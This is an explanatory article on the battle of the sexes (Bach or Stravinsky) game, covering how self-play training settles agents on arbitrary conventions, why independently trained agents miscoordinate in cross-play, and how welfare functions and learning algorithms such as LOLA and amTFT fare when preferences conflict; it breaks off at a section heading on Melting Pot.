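# Self-play conventions in battle-of-the-sexes games and miscoordination with strangers

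## The game, its conventions and why self-play picks one

The battle of the sexes is a two-player game in which both players gain by making the same choice but prefer different choices. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced it in 1957 with a story about a man and a woman who want to spend the evening together. He prefers a prize fight and she prefers a ballet, but each would rather attend the other's event together than their own favourite alone. Many later writers drop the couple and call the game Bach or Stravinsky, after a choice between two concerts.

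The game matters for machine learning because software agents can learn to play it well in training and still fail with a partner they didn't train with. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and deploy them without coordinating first. If the systems have learned different ways of sharing the gains, both companies can end up with nothing.

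### Payoffs and equilibria

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the Bach fan, who earns more when both players choose Bach. The second is the payoff to the Stravinsky fan, who earns more when both choose Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues use these payoffs, as does *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of multi-agent test environments from DeepMind. The two role names come from *Melting Pot 2.0*.

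| | Stravinsky fan chooses Bach | Stravinsky fan chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach fan chooses Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bach fan chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The game has two pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises. In one, both choose Bach. The Bach fan gets 3 and the Stravinsky fan gets 2, and either would get 0 by switching alone. In the other, both choose Stravinsky and the payoffs are reversed.

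There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Let p be the probability that the Bach fan chooses Bach and q the probability that the Stravinsky fan chooses Bach. The Bach fan's expected payoff is 3q from choosing Bach and 2(1 − q) from choosing Stravinsky. A player is willing to randomise only when both choices have the same expected payoff, so 3q = 2(1 − q), which gives q = 2/5. The Stravinsky fan's expected payoff is 2p from Bach and 3(1 − p) from Stravinsky, and the same condition gives p = 3/5. Each player therefore chooses their own favourite with probability 3/5. They meet at Bach with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25 and at Stravinsky with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 6/25, so they match 48% of the time. Each player's expected payoff is 3 × 6/25 + 2 × 6/25 = 1.2.

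The mixed equilibrium treats the players alike, but each earns less in it than the 2 that the less favoured player gets in either pure equilibrium. A shared random signal would fix this. If both players see the same fair coin and choose Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, each earns 2.5 on average, and neither wants to deviate once the coin has landed. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and Stastny and colleagues regard the fair coin as intuitively the most reasonable way to play this game. Players who meet many times can reach the same average by taking turns. Both solutions require the players to share something, either a coin that both can see or an understanding about whose turn comes first, and strangers may have neither.

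### Conventions

Each of the two pure equilibria can serve as a convention. The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view. Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and more than one combination would work. For example, when a telephone call drops, one person must call back while the other waits, and drivers must all keep to the same side of the road. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a recurring problem of this kind, and people keep to it because the others do.

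The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition as five conditions, which must all be common knowledge in the group (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
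4. Everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is another regularity, incompatible with the first, to which everyone would prefer general conformity if at least all but one conformed to it.

The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary, in the sense that the group could have settled on something else.

Bach or Stravinsky meets Lewis's third condition even though its players have opposite favourites. The condition is that coincidence of interest predominates, by which Lewis means that the differences between the players' payoffs within one cell should be small compared with some of the differences between cells. In one of his own examples, two people choose a meeting place, and one likes the first place best while the other likes the third. The largest difference within a cell is 0.5 and the largest between cells is 1.5. In Bach or Stravinsky the figures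 are 1 and 3, the same ratio. Lewis's example also has a middle place that gives both people 1.2. Bach or Stravinsky has no such compromise, but it still meets his criterion.

His concept of a coordination equilibrium also separates the game from the prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination equilibrium, nobody would be better off if any one player, oneself or another, had acted differently. When both players choose Bach, the Stravinsky fan doesn't want either player to switch alone, since either switch leads to a payoff of 0. In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who both confess lose 8 each, two who both stay silent lose 2 each, and a lone confessor loses 1 while the silent partner loses 10. Confessing is better whatever the other does, so mutual confession is the only equilibrium. It is not a coordination equilibrium, because each prisoner wishes the other had kept quiet.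 Players in Bach or Stravinsky have no such temptation to defect. Stastny and colleagues make this point about an asymmetric version of the game, which they do not class as a social dilemma because agents cannot gain from miscoordinating.

In common-reward games, by contrast, all players receive the same reward and so never disagree about which outcome is best. The simplest gives each player 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. The players may still fail to match, but neither cares which option they match on. Stastny and colleagues call this a pure coordination problem and contrast it with a bargaining problem, which has several Pareto-optimal equilibria (no alternative helps one player without hurting the other) over which the players have conflicting preferences. Bach or Stravinsky is a bargaining problem. A method for training agents to coordinate with strangers in a common-reward game only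 has to get them to choose the same option. In Bach or Stravinsky, the option they match on also determines who receives 3 and who receives 2, so good results in common-reward games do not show that a method will work in bargaining problems.

Machine-learning researchers use the word "convention" more loosely than Lewis did. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) defines a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game. Two conventions are incompatible if combining one player's part of the first with the other player's part of the second does not give an equilibrium. This definition drops Lewis's requirement of common knowledge, which a small trained network could hardly meet. Some philosophers have objected to that requirement for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Tyler Burge's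 example of an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. Burge holds that convention still governs the language, because it arose by historical accident and the society's members could have learned another with similar effort. An agent whose partners have always chosen Bach is in much the same position. In what follows, a convention is one of several stable ways to coordinate, which each player keeps to because the others do.

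### How learning settles on one convention

Nothing in the payoffs favours Bach over Stravinsky, yet learning agents end up with one of them. These agents usually train by self-play, practising with copies of themselves or with fixed training partners while each adjusts to what the others currently do. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that self-play works so well in games like Go because one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games every equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the training finds. In a game with several incompatible conventions, agents can count on the equilibrium payoff only with the partners they trained with.

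A very simple learning rule is enough to produce the effect. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analyse two players who keep adjusting their probabilities in whichever direction raises their own expected payoff. This is gradient ascent, the principle behind most training of neural networks. In Bach or Stravinsky the Bach fan's expected payoff is

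3pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q).

Raising p slightly changes this at the rate 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2. The Stravinsky fan's expected payoff is 2pq + 3(1 − p)(1 − q), and raising q changes it at the rate 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3. Under gradient ascent each probability moves at the speed of its own rate, so, writing p′ and q′ for those speeds,

p′ = 5q − 2 and q′ = 5p − 3.

Each player's movement depends only on what the other is doing. The Bach fan moves towards Bach whenever q exceeds 2/5, and the Stravinsky fan moves towards Bach whenever p exceeds 3/5. Both speeds are zero at p = 3/5 and q = 2/5, which is the mixed equilibrium again. Adding the two equations gives

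(p + q − 1)′ = 5(p + q − 1).

Because p + q − 1 changes in proportion to itself, it moves away from 0 exponentially and never changes sign. If p + q starts even slightly above 1, it rises until both players always choose Bach, and if it starts below 1, it falls until both always choose Stravinsky. A probability has to stop at 0 or 1, but this never moves the pair across the line p + q = 1. Players who start exactly on that line converge to the mixed equilibrium, but any small disturbance off the line then sends them towards one of the pure equilibria.

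The condition p + q > 1 can be rewritten as p > 1 − q, which means the Bach fan is more likely to choose Bach than the Stravinsky fan is to choose Stravinsky. The player who starts out more likely to choose their own favourite gets that outcome.

Suppose that p starts at 0.50 and q at 0.55. At first p rises at a speed of 0.75 and q falls at a speed of 0.5, so both players move towards their own favourites, the Bach fan faster. Once p passes 0.6, the Stravinsky fan does better by moving towards Bach. By then q has fallen only to about 0.51, and it now climbs to 1. If p starts at 0.45 and q at 0.50 instead, the mirror image follows and both players end at Stravinsky.

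Singh and colleagues prove that in games with two players and two actions, the players' average payoffs under this rule always converge to those of some Nash equilibrium. For the class of games that includes Bach or Stravinsky, they show that the strategies themselves settle at an equilibrium on the edge of the range. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, though this hardly matters for two players who will only ever play each other.

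The outcome would depend on the starting point even without a conflict of interest. If both players earned 2.5 whenever they matched, the equations would become p′ = 5q − 2.5 and q′ = 5p − 2.5, and p + q − 1 would grow exactly as before. The conflict only moves the balance point, from one half for both players to 3/5 and 2/5, and gives each player a stake in which option they settle on. In the prisoner's dilemma with Lewis's numbers, by contrast, raising the probability of confessing increases a prisoner's payoff at the rate 1 + y, where y is the probability that the other confesses. This rate is always positive, so every pair ends in mutual confession wherever it starts.

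The model assumes that steps are infinitely small, that both players know both sets of payoffs, and that each always sees the other's exact probability. A strategy is a single number, with no memory of earlier rounds. Singh and colleagues sketch a proof that extends their result to finite steps that shrink over time, and they note that players who see only each other's moves could follow a noisy version of the rule. In that version, chance early moves could push a pair across the dividing line, so the starting point alone would not determine the outcome. Neural networks have many thousands of adjustable numbers, and whatever boundary separates their conventions will not be a straight line through a square. The model is therefore good evidence that small accidents can decide which convention emerges, but poor evidence of how often a particular algorithm will reach each one.

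Under other learning rules, the convention can depend on the order in which players update. Lerer and Peysakhovich study players who take turns switching to their best response, the policy with the highest payoff against a given partner or mixture of partners. Suppose the Bach fan currently plays Bach and the Stravinsky fan plays Stravinsky. Whoever updates first switches to the other player's favourite, because matching gives a payoff of 2 and holding out gives 0, and that favourite becomes the convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich call the set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium its basin of attraction. For gradient ascent in Bach or Stravinsky, the two basins are triangles of equal size.

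In practice, a random number generator sets the starting point. Researchers call each independent training run a seed, since the runs differ only in their random numbers. If the generator treats Bach and Stravinsky alike, for instance by drawing p and q uniformly between 0 and 1, then p + q is above 1 as often as below it, and each convention emerges from about half of the seeds. Lerer and Peysakhovich observed such a split in a traffic game where ten agents steer through a grid to reach their goals. In some training runs the agents learned to drive on the left, and in others on the right. They earned high rewards with their training partners and lower ones with agents from runs that had settled on the other side. No driver has a reason to prefer either side, so the experiment shows that runs diverge but does not test the effect of conflicting preferences.

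### What it costs to meet a stranger

Cross-play is the pairing of agents from separate training runs. Researchers usually record the results in a square matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the score of an agent from run i with a partner from run j. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which agents earn with their own training partners, and the other entries are cross-play scores. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) takes the difference between the average self-play and cross-play scores and treats a large gap as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their training. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) likewise names arbitrary conventions as a common product of self-play. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu and colleagues (2020) argue that if agents from different runs of the same method cannot coordinate with each other, they are unlikely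 to coordinate with agents from a different process, let alone with people, so cross-play can stand in for those harder tests.

One can work out the scores for Bach or Stravinsky by hand. A Bach fan from one seed plays once with a Stravinsky fan from another, and each follows the convention from its own training.

| Bach fan's seed settled on | Stravinsky fan's seed settled on | Pay (Bach fan, Stravinsky fan) |
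|---|---|---|
| Bach | Bach | 3, 2 |
| Bach | Stravinsky | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | Bach | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | Stravinsky | 2, 3 |

Training partners only ever meet in the first and last rows, where they earn an average of 2.5 each. When agents from different seeds are paired, all four rows are equally likely, so the average is (2.5 + 0 + 0 + 2.5) / 4 = 1.25. This is half the self-play score, although every agent plays perfectly with its own partner. The players miscoordinate in the second row because both choose their own favourite, and in the third because each chooses the other's. The average of 1.25 is barely above the 1.2 of the mixed equilibrium. It is also the most that two players can earn on average without a shared signal if both choose their own favourite with the same probability.

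This calculation assumes a single round and agents with fixed policies. Researchers call the second condition zero-shot coordination, in which agents may not alter their policies when they face an unseen partner (*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, 2023). Over many rounds, an agent that adjusts to its partner could recover much of the loss, but only if it learned to adjust during training.

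The figure of 1.25 also depends on the even split between conventions. If a share b of the seeds settles on Bach, two independent seeds agree with probability b² + (1 − b)². At b = 0.8 that is 68%, and the average cross-play payoff rises to 1.7. The payoff rises only because the training method produces one convention more often, so a good cross-play score between seeds of one method can overstate how well its agents coordinate with strangers. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* therefore also pairs agents with partners from other training methods. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* varies the implementation details of a single algorithm and pairs the resulting agents.

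The usual scoring has a second weakness, which matters only when preferences conflict. *ConventionPlay* (2026) identifies conventions from the cross-play matrix by counting two policies as compatible when they earn a high joint return, and it allows for some conventions scoring much higher than others. In Bach or Stravinsky, both conventions yield a joint return of 5, so the matrix would correctly sort the seeds into two groups but rank the groups as equal, even though each player strictly prefers a different one.

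An agent's best choice with a stranger depends on what the stranger will do. If all the other players have settled on Stravinsky, a Bach fan earns 2 by choosing Stravinsky and 0 by choosing Bach. Agapiou and colleagues test this situation with one Bach fan among seven players who always choose Stravinsky. The Bach fan's best response is to choose Stravinsky too, even though that rules out earning 3. A Bach fan who has learned only to play Bach will not do this.

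Lewis observed that people should do their part in a convention only if they are confident enough that the others will do theirs, and that the payoffs determine how much confidence is enough. Here the Bach fan should choose Bach if the probability that its partner will choose Bach is above 40%. A stranger drawn at random from the seeds above chooses Bach half the time, so the Bach fan's best response is Bach, which earns 1.5 on average against 1 for Stravinsky. By the same calculation, the Stravinsky fan's best response is Stravinsky. If both agents play these best responses, they never match, and each earns 0.

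## Independently trained learners in a repeated matrix game

Repeated play gives agents a chance to recover from a mismatch, since a player who prefers Bach can switch in the next round after seeing the partner choose Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues tested whether agents from separate training runs recover, using learning algorithms designed to bring about cooperation. Agents that had settled on different outcomes in training generally did not.

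### Rules for choosing between the equilibria

In a bargaining problem, the players rank the Pareto-optimal equilibria differently. Stastny and colleagues regard the game with payoffs 3, 2 and 2, 3 as an easy case because it is symmetric, meaning that if the players can reach payoffs (a, b), they can also reach (b, a). Neither player has a better claim than the other, so an even split looks natural. Stastny and colleagues focus instead on an asymmetric version.

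| | Stravinsky fan chooses Bach | Stravinsky fan chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach fan chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bach fan chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each player still prefers the same equilibrium, but the two equilibria are no longer symmetric, and an impartial outsider could justify either on principle. A welfare function makes such a justification precise by assigning one number to each pair of payoffs, and a developer can train agents to maximise that number. Three common welfare functions give three different results.

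| Welfare function | Always Bach (4, 1) | Always Stravinsky (2, 2) | Fair shared coin (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum of the payoffs) | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian (smaller payoff) | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash (product of the payoffs) | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

The Nash function multiplies the players' gains over what they get when bargaining fails, which is 0 for both in this game. If a shared coin lands on Bach with probability b, the Bach fan expects 2 + 2b and the Stravinsky fan expects 2 − b. The product is 4 + 2b − 2b², which is largest when b = 1/2, a fair coin.

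Welfare functions rule out some equilibria. Suppose a game has two equilibria, with payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11). Stastny and colleagues call the second unreasonable because no impartial welfare function prefers it. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the players' names does not change its value. Swapping the names turns (1, 11) into (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than that for both players. This test does not rank (4, 1) against (2, 2), because neither is better for both players, with or without the swap.

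Two careful developers could therefore train their agents on different welfare functions, each for a defensible reason. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. They refer to the developers, or whoever deploys the agents, as principals.

### The two learning algorithms

One of the algorithms, LOLA, contains no welfare function. Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). A LOLA learner predicts its partner's next learning step and accounts for its own effect on that step, whereas an ordinary gradient learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment.

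Write V₁ and V₂ for the two agents' expected total payoffs, and θ₁ and θ₂ for the adjustable numbers that set their policies. Ordinary gradient ascent raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step that the partner would take as an ordinary learner. For small steps, this gives the update

δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂),

where δ is the agent's own step size and η is the step size it assumes for its partner. The part before the plus sign is ordinary gradient ascent. After it, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains when the partner's policy shifts, and the last factor measures how agent 1's own change alters the direction of that shift. The product steers agent 1 towards policies that make it worthwhile for the partner to move in a direction agent 1 likes.

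Foerster and colleagues compared ordinary learners with LOLA learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players meet repeatedly. Across 50 training runs, ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, without being programmed to do so.

The other algorithm is approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which Lerer and Peysakhovich devised for social dilemmas. Their version trains agents to maximise the sum of the payoffs, and Stastny and colleagues generalised it to any welfare function the developer supplies. Before deployment, the agent learns a cooperative policy for both players that maximises this function and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward. During play, it compares the reward from the partner's actual move with the reward that the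 cooperative move would have brought. If the partner profits from deviating, the agent punishes for a while and then returns to cooperation.

They ran amTFT with two welfare functions. One was the utilitarian sum of the players' rewards. The other was inequity-averse, and subtracts from that sum a penalty proportional to the gap between the players' recent rewards. If β is the weight on the gap, coordinating on Bach is worth 5 − 3β in a single round and coordinating on Stravinsky is worth 4, so the inequity-averse function favours Stravinsky once β exceeds 1/3.

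### Results in four environments

Stastny and colleagues ran both algorithms in four environments, chosen to separate the temptation to defect from disagreement about the best outcome.

| Environment | Can a player gain by defecting? | Do the players rank the good outcomes differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Iterated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
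| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid and pick up coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Both do best if each takes only coins of its own colour. The bargaining version has Cooperation coins, which the players can collect only by stepping on them together, and Disagreement coins, which a player can collect only if they match its own colour. Always taking Cooperation coins gives the largest total but benefits one player more. Under a welfare function that accounts for equality, the less favoured player therefore sometimes takes a Disagreement coin.

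The payoffs differ across environments, so Stastny and colleagues convert them to a normalised score. For each welfare function w in the experiment, they calculate

(w of the pair's play − w of failed cooperation) / (best possible w − w of failed cooperation)

and keep the largest result. In the asymmetric matrix game, failed cooperation means a payoff of 0 for both. A pair that always meets at Bach scores 5/5 = 1 on the utilitarian function. A pair that always meets at Stravinsky scores only 4/5 on that function but 1 on the inequity-averse one, so it also gets 1. A pair that meets at Stravinsky in half the rounds and misses in the rest gets 0.5. The score measures how well two agents coordinate and leaves out which of them does better from it.

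In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents typically cooperated in both self-play and cross-play. In the two bargaining environments, cross-play scores were slightly lower than self-play scores when both agents came from runs with the same welfare function, and much lower when the welfare functions differed.

The contrast between the two games is clearest with LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma, every pair of agents from separate runs cooperated. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, LOLA agents reached Pareto-optimal outcomes with their training partners, but the outcomes differed between runs, and cross-play between those runs failed. The prisoner's dilemma has one cooperative outcome that any two reciprocating agents can share. Reciprocity helps little in Bach or Stravinsky, because two agents that copy each other's last move and start at different options will switch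 options every round and keep miscoordinating.

Some of the gap follows from how Stastny and colleagues sorted the runs. LOLA has no stated welfare function, so they grouped its runs afterwards by the outcome each reached, which made pairs from different groups almost certain to do badly in the matrix game. The more informative finding is that one algorithm, unchanged between runs, produced more than one group. In the bargaining Coin Game, the same algorithm mostly reached egalitarian outcomes, the groups were close together, and pairing runs from different groups caused little additional failure.

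When amTFT trained on the utilitarian function in the matrix game, it sometimes learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and they discarded those agents. They also discarded LOLA runs in the bargaining Coin Game in which neither agent became competent at collecting coins, and tuned the training settings for the best results in self-play. A developer who checks agents before release would do much the same. But the discarded amTFT agents suggest that two developers could agree on a welfare function and still deploy incompatible agents, unless both checked what their agents had learned.

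### Agents that can change their rule

amTFT has no means of handling a disagreement over welfare functions, and it fails differently in the two bargaining environments. In the matrix game, it does not count a partner's insistence on Stravinsky as defection, since the partner earns nothing by it. The agent simply carries on choosing Bach. In the Coin Game, it does count some moves as defection that in fact serve another impartial welfare function, and it punishes them.

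To address both problems, Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies. A norm, in their definition, specifies how players should behave, how to judge whether someone has deviated, and what to do then. A norm-adaptive policy can follow more than one norm and selects among them on the basis of the history of play. Their example, amTFT(W), takes a set W of welfare functions in place of a single one, and works as follows:

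1. It picks one welfare function from W, at random or by a preference order, and plays accordingly.
2. If the partner's behaviour fits a different welfare function, it draws again from W.
3. If the partner is defecting, it punishes, as the original does.

The check for disagreement comes before the check for defection, so the agent does not punish a partner for following another reasonable rule.

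In the matrix game, this brought average cross-play payoffs close to the best attainable, and coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common. A simplified calculation suggests why it works so well. If both agents hold both functions, draw with equal probability and notice every mismatch after one round, each draw has an even chance of producing agreement. A pair then loses one round on average, compared with the 20 rounds of an amTFT training episode in this game.

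The results for the bargaining Coin Game are less clear-cut. The table shows the normalised cross-play scores, with one player's set of welfare functions in the rows and the other's in the columns.

| | Utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

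Against a purely inequity-averse partner, a utilitarian agent scores 0.12, and adding the inequity-averse function to its set raises that to 0.91. But two rigid agents with different functions score 0.92 when the roles are reversed. The likely reason is that Cooperation coins favour one of the players. If the favoured player is utilitarian and the other is inequity-averse, each follows the rule that suits it, so the less favoured player takes Disagreement coins and its partner punishes it. With the rules swapped, the favoured player would tolerate Disagreement coins that its partner never tries to take, so there is no conflict. In the matrix game, by contrast, both players get 0 if the Bach fan plays Stravinsky and the Stravinsky fan plays Bach.

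Flexibility may also lower scores slightly. The score was 0.82 when two utilitarian agents met, but 0.69 when the column player held both functions. This seems to conflict with Stastny and colleagues' statement that replacing a rigid agent with a flexible one whose set includes the same function leaves neither player worse off. The table gives no error margins, and the reversed pairing scored 0.85, so the drop may be noise. It may also reflect time lost when the flexible agent started with the wrong function.

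### Robust agents are exploitable

A flexible agent can coordinate with more partners, but a stubborn partner can exploit that flexibility. Stastny and colleagues give the example of an agent willing to follow either the utilitarian or the inequity-averse welfare function. If its partner accepts only the inequity-averse function, the flexible agent always ends up following that one.

The payoffs are asymmetric, so the principals prefer different outcomes. Suppose each can deploy either a flexible agent or a rigid one that insists on its principal's favourite. If we ignore the few rounds that flexible agents lose while searching, two of them are equally likely to end up at Bach or Stravinsky.

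| | Flexible Stravinsky fan | Rigid Stravinsky fan |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible Bach fan** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Rigid Bach fan** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the Bach fan is flexible, the Stravinsky fan's principal gains by deploying a rigid agent, which earns 2 instead of 1.5. Likewise, if the Stravinsky fan is flexible, a rigid agent earns the Bach fan's principal 4 instead of 3. If both agents are rigid, both principals get nothing. This is a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield but both do worst if neither does. Like their agents, the principals face two equilibria that they rank differently. Stastny and colleagues allow for this with higher-order norms, which are rules for choosing among rules, but they note that agents could disagree about those as well.

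Stastny and colleagues also offer a formal argument. Suppose the Bach fan plays its part in one equilibrium while its partner plays its part in another. The Bach fan cannot earn more than it would by joining the partner's equilibrium, because otherwise that would not be an equilibrium. In the matrix game, this caps the Bach fan at 2 against a partner committed to Stravinsky. They state a stronger bound, the smaller of the player's payoffs in the two equilibria, but their reasoning does not seem to support it. An equilibrium limits what a player can gain by changing its own policy, but not what it gets when the partner changes. Applied to the partner, the weaker bound still supports their main point, that adapting to partners with other conventions upsets the equilibrium an agent trained for. Suppose the Bach fan normally meets its partner at Bach, where the partner earns 1, but gives way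 to any partner that insists on Stravinsky. The partner can then exploit this flexibility and earn 2 by insisting, so meeting at Bach is no longer an equilibrium.

Without any flexibility, the outcome can be much worse than the bound. They prove that in repeated games of this kind, some welfare-maximising policies eventually hold both players to their minimax payoff or less. The minimax payoff is the most a player can secure when its partner tries to minimise its payoff. These policies cooperate until the partner departs from the expected behaviour, and then punish forever. In the asymmetric game, the Bach fan punishes by choosing Bach, which limits the Stravinsky fan to 1, and the Stravinsky fan punishes by choosing Stravinsky. Each then plays its own favourite and earns 0, and an agent watching could not easily tell this from ordinary stubbornness.

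### What the principals would have to share

Stastny and colleagues set the symmetric game aside on the grounds that a commonly observed fair coin solves it. They argue that every impartial welfare function recommends the coin, although under the utilitarian sum it only ties with the two pure equilibria, since the total is 5 in each case. They acknowledge that this assumes the agents can see a common coin and their principals are willing to abide by it, but call the assumption minimal because principals know what they could lose by insisting on their own favourite. They add that unmodified LOLA would fail to coordinate in the symmetric game too. They report no experiment on this, but one would expect it, because their LOLA agents in the matrix games respond only to the previous pair of moves and cannot observe a coin.

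A larger assumption is that both algorithms have access to the partner's rewards. The exact version of LOLA needs them during training, and amTFT needs them during play as well. Principals might not have identical simulators, and they might not report their preferences honestly. Suppose the Stravinsky fan's principal triples its stated payoffs, so that the equilibrium payoffs appear to be (4, 3) and (2, 6). The utilitarian totals become 7 and 8, and a utilitarian agent switches from Bach to Stravinsky. A fair coin still maximizes the Nash product, because tripling one player's payoffs triples every product. Stastny and colleagues list this insensitivity to scale among the Nash function's properties, though it would not protect against every kind of false report.

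Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, had already proposed that principals coordinate on a welfare function and on a class of algorithms for maximising it. Their agents keep learning after deployment, check statistically whether the partner is learning a policy that serves the same function, and punish it for one episode if not. The agents reached the best total payoffs when paired with copies of themselves. But Clifton and Riché tested them only in the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, with the sum of rewards as the welfare function. Neither environment gives principals much reason to disagree about the function, so the results provide little evidence about Bach or Stravinsky.

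### LOLA and later methods when preferences conflict

Stastny and colleagues' LOLA agents coordinated with their training partners, but other experiments show that LOLA can fail even at that. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied pairs of learners that could predict each other's moves in a single round and updated after every round. In his game of chicken, two drivers who both swerve get 30 each, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 40 and leaves the other with 0, and a crash gives each driver −30. Ordinary learners always ended with one driver swerving and the other going straight, and small differences in their starting points decided which. LOLA learners did better for middling values of η, the step size they assume for their partner, where both swerving became the most likely result. But when Hutter used a simplified,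 first-order form of his update with a large η, both drivers went straight. That form adds a term to the formula above, so that each agent anticipates its partner's next step as well as trying to influence it.

Hutter then treated the choice of η as a move by the principals. A LOLA learner with η = 3 averaged 33 against one with η = 1, which got about 10. When both used 3, each averaged about 21, well short of the 30 they could have had by both swerving. Looking further ahead did not help either, as a learner with η = 10 earned nothing against one with η = 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, learners with η = 3 came close to the best joint payoff. Chicken differs from Bach or Stravinsky because the drivers need to do different things and have a compromise available. But both games involve a conflict over which equilibrium to reach, and his results suggest that learners that try to influence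 each other can make that conflict worse.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) reports a similar failure in a repeated version of chicken. LOLA averaged 0.94 against an ordinary learner and −85.96 against another LOLA learner. After a single update, it usually started going straight to make the opponent swerve, and two LOLA learners kept crashing.

A calculation for one round of the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game shows the same push. Let p be the Bach fan's probability of choosing Bach and q the Stravinsky fan's. The update of Foerster and colleagues gives the speeds

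p′ = 6q − 2 + 3η(6p − 2) and q′ = 3p − 2 + 6η(3q − 2).

With η = 0, these equations describe ordinary gradient ascent, and two learners who start at p = q = 0.5 end up at Bach. With η = 0.2, the same pair moves apart until p = 1 and q = 0, and stays there with a payoff of 0 each. The mismatch is stable whenever η exceeds 1/6, with each agent expecting its partner to give way. Stastny and colleagues' agents remember the previous round, so their training follows different equations, and they did reach good outcomes with their training partners.

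*COLA* (2022) traces such behaviour to an inconsistency and tries to remove it. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when the partner also uses LOLA. An earlier variant, from *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), limits the steering term so that learners can still settle at the game's stable points, but Hutter found that its simplified form also led both drivers to go straight ahead. These repairs change how an agent predicts its partner during learning. Better prediction may help two agents reach one of the equilibria together, but it does not determine which one agents from different runs should pick.

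In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), each agent adds its partner's loss to its own, with a weight c that it adjusts during learning. A positive c means goodwill. If both agents in the asymmetric game reached c = 1, each would in effect maximise the sum of the payoffs, and they would agree on Bach. This is the utilitarian rule, which the Stravinsky fan's principal has reason to reject. In the symmetric game, c = 1 would make both options worth 5 to both agents, so they would share a common reward, but separate runs could still settle on different conventions. The method also assumes access to the partner's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients, which an agent meeting a stranger would not normally have.

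A similar conflict arises in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which adapts the board game Diplomacy into a benchmark for cooperation between language models. Players negotiate and then move their units at the same time. For a small version of the map where two players border the same neutral province, the paper proves that there are at least two Pareto-efficient equilibria, one where the first player gets the province and one where the second does. Players could in principle negotiate over which to adopt, which the agents in the matrix game could not do. The proof does not show how often language models resolve the conflict.

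*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) offers more recent evidence on asymmetry by varying how differently two language-model agents value the good at stake. When the difference was small, the agents behaved alike, and the second agent held back from its short-term best response. Once the difference was large, they switched abruptly to playing close to best responses. The agents set quantities that determine a price, so neither has to match the other, but the result fits Stastny and colleagues' view that players find it easy to treat each other equally when their positions are similar and have more difficulty when they are not.

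## Bach or Stravinsky in Melting Pot: residents and visitors

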